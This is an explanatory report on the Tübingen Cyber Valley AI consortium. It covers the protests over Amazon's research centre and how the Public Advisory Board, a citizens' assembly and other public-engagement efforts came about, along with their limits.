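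Two months earlier the ministry had linked Cyber Valley itself to defence. In the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Potenziale der Verteidigungsforschung in Baden-Württemberg II* (2025), it described Cyber Valley as one of several state programmes that match the key technologies in the European Commission's defence plans. This refers to the field's potential usefulness and does not mean that Cyber Valley's researchers have taken on military work, a decision the ministry leaves to the universities and their scientists. But in 2018 the activists had to argue that AI research in the region could matter to the military, and by 2025 the state government was presenting this as an advantage.

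### Amazon's record

Many people with no strong views on machine learning objected to Amazon. In his book, Marischka describes Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service through which at least 100,000 people compete for small online tasks that pay from a few cents to several dollars. They have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay, and he says Amazon hindered their attempts to organise. Among other things, the "good neighbour" campaign criticised Amazon's business with armed forces, police and intelligence services. Amazon had supplied computing services to the CIA for years and had sold its face recognition software to American police and border agencies. The German federal police stored recordings from officers' body cameras on Amazon's servers.

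Engler called such matters irrelevant to the land sale. He said in the Universität Tübingen statement that neither the pay in Amazon's warehouses nor the taxation of internet companies would be settled in Tübingen. He was right that refusing to sell would hardly have changed either. But a council can reasonably ask what kind of company it wants on land it is selling, and his answer did not address surveillance, which is much closer to an AI laboratory's work than warehouse pay is.

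Amazon responded two weeks after the vote by announcing a "Lablet" in Tübingen, a small research unit that would work on subjects such as fairness, privacy and ways to explain an AI system's decisions. Its scientists would choose their own questions and aim to publish their results, code and data. Schölkopf, who advised the unit, said AI should serve the public and that trust required transparency. Amazon made this promise only for the Lablet, which it described as one part of the larger research centre.

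Some of the Greens on the council, who had helped to start the PAB, had also noticed that it would have no insight into the companies' own research, as Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik point out. The ethics board therefore covered university projects but not the building that had caused the most anger.

Marischka thought the focus on Amazon was too narrow. He noted that people in the region still saw Bosch as a friendly family firm, although it makes many of the sensors surveillance depends on. A campaign against one unpopular American company was easier to explain to passers-by than a critique of the whole industry, but it left the protest without a purpose once the council had voted.

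### Rents and the growth of the Obere Viehweide

Tübingen is a small town with a tight housing market, and the activists feared that well-paid newcomers would push other people out. They often cited a figure of up to 3,500 jobs. The university replied on 7 December 2018, during the first weeks of the occupation, with the press release *Kein Verdrängungswettbewerb durch Cyber Valley* (2018). It said that the 3,500 jobs were for the entire technology park and that up to 1,100 of them were already filled. Even if things went very well, Engler expected no more than 500 jobs in AI over the next few years, with many going to the university's own graduates, who already lived in Tübingen. He agreed that rents were rising but said this had been happening for years and had nothing to do with Cyber Valley.

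The correction of the 3,500 figure was fair, but the forecast of 500 soon looked too low. About a year later, Marischka and Wetzel reported plans for up to 200 people at Amazon and up to 700 at Bosch. In August 2026, Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus* reported that more than 1,000 new jobs were expected on one large plot on the Obere Viehweide, up from 700. These jobs are planned and not all will be for AI researchers, but they are part of a campus designed around AI companies.

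None of this shows how much Cyber Valley has added to rents. Estimating that would require knowing how many employees moved to Tübingen, where they live and how many homes the city built in the same period. Engler was probably right that the consortium did not start the rise. But his claim that there was no connection is hard to defend, because even a few hundred well-paid newcomers make a difference in a town already short of flats.

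### Prestige projects and teaching

Many students were also protesting for reliable basic funding at their own university, so that departments would not depend on companies or on competitions for special grants. According to the European Students' Union, the protesting students saw Cyber Valley as a symptom of a global contest for the brightest minds. Seifert reports that a speaker in the earlier debate about the civil clause had already argued that pressure to save money had forced universities to submit to their funders' interests.

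Engler pointed out that the university was benefiting, since it was setting up five new professorships in Tübingen and training students in AI with MPI-IS. This was a good answer only for computer science students. Hennig noticed a similar divide during the occupation. Most of his students were indifferent at first, but then felt forced to side with either fellow students from other faculties or their own professors.

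The state pays for teaching mainly through the universities' ordinary budgets and decides separately on programmes like Cyber Valley, so cancelling Cyber Valley would not automatically have brought more money for seminars in history or German literature. Still, both kinds of spending come from the same state budget. The government made a political choice when it found several hundred million euros for one field, and the students were asking it to choose differently.

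### Decisions without public debate

The activists won their clearest concession on this point. In his recollections for Cyber Valley, Hennig admits that the researchers had never tried to tell the town what was happening on the hill. It had not occurred to them that anyone would want to know, he writes, because many of them thought of their work as "a nerdy niche". He found that winter very stressful but is now grateful for it. Many of his colleagues, from doctoral students to professors, began to explain their work in public, often to hostile audiences.

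DFG-VK gives a different account, saying the city, the university, the companies and the researchers answered criticism with silence or slander. That is hard to reconcile with the debate Engler took part in or the university's detailed reply on housing. The complaint is easier to understand given that the occupiers had asked to take part in decisions, not just be informed about them, and mostly got information and discussion. The PAB, a later citizens' assembly and an exhibition all resulted from the protest, but none gave residents a vote on the consortium's plans.

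The land sale was an exception, since an elected council decided it in a public meeting after more than a year of argument. But DFG-VK complained that the contracts between the partners remained secret despite promises of openness, and in March 2021 the alliance rallied in front of the town hall again.

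## What does the Public Advisory Board do, and what has it changed?

The Public Advisory Board (PAB) is a small independent committee that discusses the ethical and social side of Cyber Valley's research. The consortium announced it on 27 August 2019, about eight months after the occupation of the Kupferbau ended (University of Stuttgart, *Cyber Valley establishes Public Advisory Board*, 2019). No plan for the board from before the occupation is publicly known. Greens on Tübingen's city council helped start the board, and Cyber Valley now calls it an outcome of the protests.

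The consortium's 2019 announcement of the board did not mention the occupation. Theresia Bauer, then science minister, argued that people needed confidence in the opportunities of AI and that this required transparency and dialogue. The clearest sign of the dispute was a board seat for a city council member, which Cyber Valley justified by citing the council's constructive and critical role in the local debate.

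### Who sits on it

The state's science minister appoints the members. Bauer chose nine people in addition to the councillor. In December 2026, Cyber Valley listed six members. Apart from the councillor, one of them was not among the original nine.

| Member | Background | On the board in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regina Ammicht Quinn | Ethicist, University of Tübingen | Yes, as spokesperson |
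| Lorena Jaume-Palasí | Founder of the Ethical Tech Society, a non-profit organisation | Yes |
| Katharina Schmidt | Founder of apic.ai, a start-up that uses AI to study why bees die | Yes |
| Nicola Wettmarshausen | Science journalist, founder of a citizen science project | Yes |
| City council seat | Elected councillor | Yes, Karin Widmayer |
| Patrick Klügel | University of Tübingen | Yes, joined later |
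| Ulrich Hemel | Director of the Weltethos Institute, an ethics institute in Tübingen | No |
| Armin Grunwald | Philosopher of technology, head of the federal parliament's technology assessment office | No |
| Heinrich Bülthoff | Retired director of a Max Planck institute in Tübingen | No |
| Sandra Richter | Director of the German Literature Archive | No |
| Lukas Weber | Student and climate activist in Heidelberg | No |

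The board first met in September 2019. It elected Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson at its second meeting on 13 November, according to Cyber Valley (2019). Hemel became deputy spokesperson on 5 March 2020.

Judging by the listed affiliations, no member works for one of the founding companies, but the board has closer ties to the state and the universities. The minister who appoints it also chairs the supervisory board of Cyber Valley GmbH, which the PAB now advises. Two of the six current members belong to the University of Tübingen, a founding partner. One of them, Klügel, was Cyber Valley's public engagement manager in 2021, according to an interview listed on Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* page. He knows the consortium well, but he is now helping to question an organisation he used to represent.

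Bauer had said she particularly wanted the younger generation's view. Weber, the student she appointed to provide it, has left, and none of the current members is listed as a student. The original list of members included no one from NoCyberValley.

### How a review works

The PAB's original job was to look at applications to the Research Fund, the companies' shared pool of research money. The procedure has four steps:

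1. One of the Cyber Valley research groups applies for money.
2. The PAB's members, who have access to every application, consider what the project could mean for society and which ethical problems it raises. They can ask for more information.
3. They attend the meeting of the Research Fund Board, where they can voice concerns, recommend changes and argue their case.
4. The Research Fund Board decides on scientific merit.

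Politicians, scientists and industry representatives sit on the Research Fund Board, with academics in the majority. Companies therefore have a say in which projects get money, but the scientists can outvote them. Cyber Valley says the Public Advisory Board (PAB) has the right to speak at these meetings but doesn't mention a vote. The published funding criteria don't include a project's ethical quality, so the PAB can influence a decision only by persuading the voting members.

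Much less is known about the feedback applicants receive. The published rules allow the PAB to ask questions and make recommendations, but they do not require it to write an opinion or the applicant to answer one. An applicant could apparently ignore the advice and still receive the grant.

The PAB also did not review the projects approved in the fund's first round, because Cyber Valley introduced the review only with the second call for proposals.

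### What is known of its results

Cyber Valley does not appear to have published how many proposals the PAB has reviewed. The number is probably small, because only nine groups could apply in the second round and the fund does not seem to have grown since. No project is publicly known to have changed because of a review. Some changes may have happened in conversation, before anyone wrote them down, but outsiders cannot check.

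The board's general advice is easier to trace. At its second meeting, the board recommended that scientists think about possible applications and their effects on society early in their research. It then began working out how to help them do this, with the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI and the United Nations' development goals as possible starting points. Jaume-Palasí had been a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines.

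Some of that help came from two members' institutes. In June and July 2021 Hemel's Weltethos Institute and Ammicht Quinn's ethics centre at the university held a workshop for Cyber Valley scientists, who mainly wanted to write better ethics statements for their funding applications. They discussed cases from their own work, including discrimination, the ownership of data and research with both civil and military uses. All the participants found the workshop useful, according to the Weltethos Institute's *AI research and ethics* (2021).

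Hemel and his own institute differed on how much the scientists had learned. When he became deputy spokesperson, after only three meetings of the board, he said that the researchers' ethical sensitivity had already "developed enormously" (Cyber Valley, 2020). More than a year later, his institute noted that ethics statements were often still written from a mostly technical view, as if an ethical problem had one permanently valid solution. The later judgment is more believable, because it came from people who had just worked through actual cases with the researchers, while Hemel was speaking on the occasion of his election.

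The board no longer has the task that brought it closest to decision-making, which was reviewing proposals for the Research Fund. In December 2020 its central task was still to evaluate projects supported by the fund, according to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board publishes mission statement*. Ammicht Quinn now counts reviewing proposals among the board's "initial responsibilities". Cyber Valley's current description does not mention the fund and lists the board's tasks as advising Cyber Valley GmbH, raising critical issues and taking part in public discussion. The most likely reason for the change is that the fund ran low and there was little left to review, though Cyber Valley has not explained it.

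### The limits of its power

By its own description, the PAB has neither the mandate nor the authority to prevent research, and "usually not the interest" either. Individual scientists remain responsible for their work, and the board wants to help them recognise its consequences.

Even when reviewing proposals was its main task, the PAB saw only applications to the Research Fund. It did not see the far larger body of research that the state pays for through universities and institutes, or work funded by grants from other sources. The IARPA-funded work that the activists criticised would not have come before the board unless the same scientists had also applied to the fund.

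From 2019 to 2024 the state gave the PAB €170,000, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. That is about €28,000 a year, too little to employ even one full-time researcher. The total is about 0.04 per cent of the €433 million in the state's list of support for Cyber Valley, though most of that money is for buildings, which don't need ethical review. The €5 million Research Fund is a fairer comparison, and the PAB's funding equals a little over 3 per cent of it.

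The board can also draw on staff at Cyber Valley GmbH, where Teresa Staiger is responsible for AI ethics and civil society. The job advertisement for this field (*KI Ethik und Zivilgesellschaft*) lists preparing the PAB's meetings and developing workshops with it among the duties. This gives the members practical support that the €170,000 could hardly buy, but it also means that their everyday work depends on the organisation they are supposed to advise.

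### Does the board buy acceptance?

Critics of ethics boards use "ethics-washing" to mean setting up a committee to look responsible while changing little. Daily Nous' *When There's No Fun in Funding*, a guest post on a website for philosophers, describes researchers who chair such boards and come to feel that the boards exist mainly to satisfy rules. The post is not about Cyber Valley, but the suspicion fits a board that can only advise. Marischka and Wetzel published their account of the protests several months after the PAB began work, but did not mention it. They evidently did not see the PAB as an important answer to the demand for a democratic say.

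Cyber Valley and the state have made the suspicion plausible. Promoting acceptance of the technology is one of the GmbH's official tasks. In 2025 the science ministry told the state parliament that Cyber Valley's public events had helped to make AI more accepted in society and business. It cited no survey to support this. In the same answer it praised the PAB for its part in a broad public debate, but named no research project that the board had improved.

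Ammicht Quinn replies that the PAB never saw itself as a moral control body. She thinks its purpose was to bring social questions into discussions of AI research and to show scientists that they needed other disciplines. This is a fair description of an advisory board, and the members should not be blamed for not using a veto they never had. But her reply does not answer the charge of ethics-washing, because a board with no control can still make a project look as if someone controls it. Published reviews would answer the charge better by showing residents whether the members had objected to anything and whether the scientists had listened.

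The PAB, which the minister appointed, does at least raise some of the protesters' concerns in its current description on Cyber Valley's website. It lists new military applications, the concentration of power in a few hands and dependence on individual companies among the risks of AI. In 2018, activists had to interrupt a presentation to raise such points.

Stanford University gives a similar panel more power. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that scientists must complete before a large AI institute at the university releases their grant. Applicants describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from fields including medicine and anthropology responds, several times if necessary. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the large projects and 29 per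 cent of the small ones went through at least one round of comments and replies, and 58 per cent of the researchers who responded to a survey felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. One team developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that others could use it to find poisons. The panel urged stronger precautions, and the team consulted policymakers and industry. The team's request for more guidance led the panel to develop a framework against the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Rejections are possible but rare. The survey cannot show how much of the review's influence comes from its power over funding, because it relied on the researchers' own impressions and had no comparison group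 that went through the same review without that power. The rule does ensure that every applicant takes part, including those who would never have volunteered.

### The citizens' assembly

In 2024 forty residents of Baden-Württemberg met as a citizens' assembly on "AI and Freedom". The organisers chose them by lot to bring in people who would not normally attend a debate about research policy. The assembly held four sessions, spread over several months according to Schild's *Finally having a say on AI*. The members discussed how AI affects their own freedom and society's, questioned experts and worked out recommendations for the science ministry.

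The assembly's organisers were two centres at the University of Tübingen: Ammicht Quinn's ethics centre and RHET AI, which studies how scientists communicate about AI. The Excellence Strategy, a national funding programme for universities, funded it, according to the university's *BürgerInnen gestalten KI Forschung* (2024). Cyber Valley GmbH supported the project but did not pay for it. Cyber Valley gives itself too much credit by listing the assembly among the initiatives it launched after the occupation.

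The assembly's central demand was for more public participation in AI research, according to *Citizens jury wants more participation in AI research* by Mehr Demokratie, a German association for direct democracy that had advised the project. The occupiers of the Kupferbau had also wanted a say in the university's decisions. The assembly's forty members, who were chosen by lot, asked for a milder form of the same thing, which makes it harder to dismiss as the concern of a few activists in one town.

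Officials welcomed the assembly's recommendations. Petra Olschowski, Bauer's successor as science minister, said they gave important impetus to AI research. Karla Pollmann, the university's rector, wanted researchers to consider citizens' interests early on. The assembly also sent its recommendations to the PAB and to Tübingen's cluster of excellence for machine learning, according to the University of Tübingen (2025).

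The known consequences are modest. In its advertisement for the ethics post, Cyber Valley GmbH asked that the new employee take the recommendations into account when developing ways to talk with civil society. Members of the assembly helped organise *Democracy & AI*, a Cyber Valley public evening for people in Stuttgart to discuss how AI research could improve the city's transport. A follow-up project called "Unsere KI" ("Our AI") continues the work. These steps give citizens more chances to talk with researchers. Helping to decide which research gets public money would be a stronger form of participation, but the ministry has not announced that citizens will do so.

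### An exhibition and other public events

The exhibition "Cyber and the City" ran in Tübingen's city museum from February 2023 to January 2024 and covered the history of AI research in the town, including the dispute about it. Its curator, Thomas Thiemeyer, says he and his colleagues took up the topic because of the protests. The exhibition opened in the same month as Amazon's research centre, the building central to the dispute.

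Thiemeyer thinks people need information before more than a few experts can discuss a technology that affects everyone. The exhibition offered that information after the main decisions, too late for visitors to influence the land sale. It could still help them judge the next one, since the campus on the hill was growing.

Cyber Valley began a programme of regular public discussions in March 2021, when it presented the plans to the city council. According to idw, the programme was meant to complement the PAB and reach different groups in society. School classes have since taken part in some of the consortium's events, including a robotics forum in Stuttgart in March 2025. These events are better suited to people who want to understand AI than to people who want to stop a particular project.

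The PAB plans to hold its next public evening with RHET AI and "Unsere KI" in Stuttgart's Altes Schloss on 15 December 2026, the tenth anniversary of Cyber Valley's launch. According to Cyber Valley (2026), the speakers will discuss who decides how AI and robots are used, focusing on social work and education, and Olschowski is due to attend.
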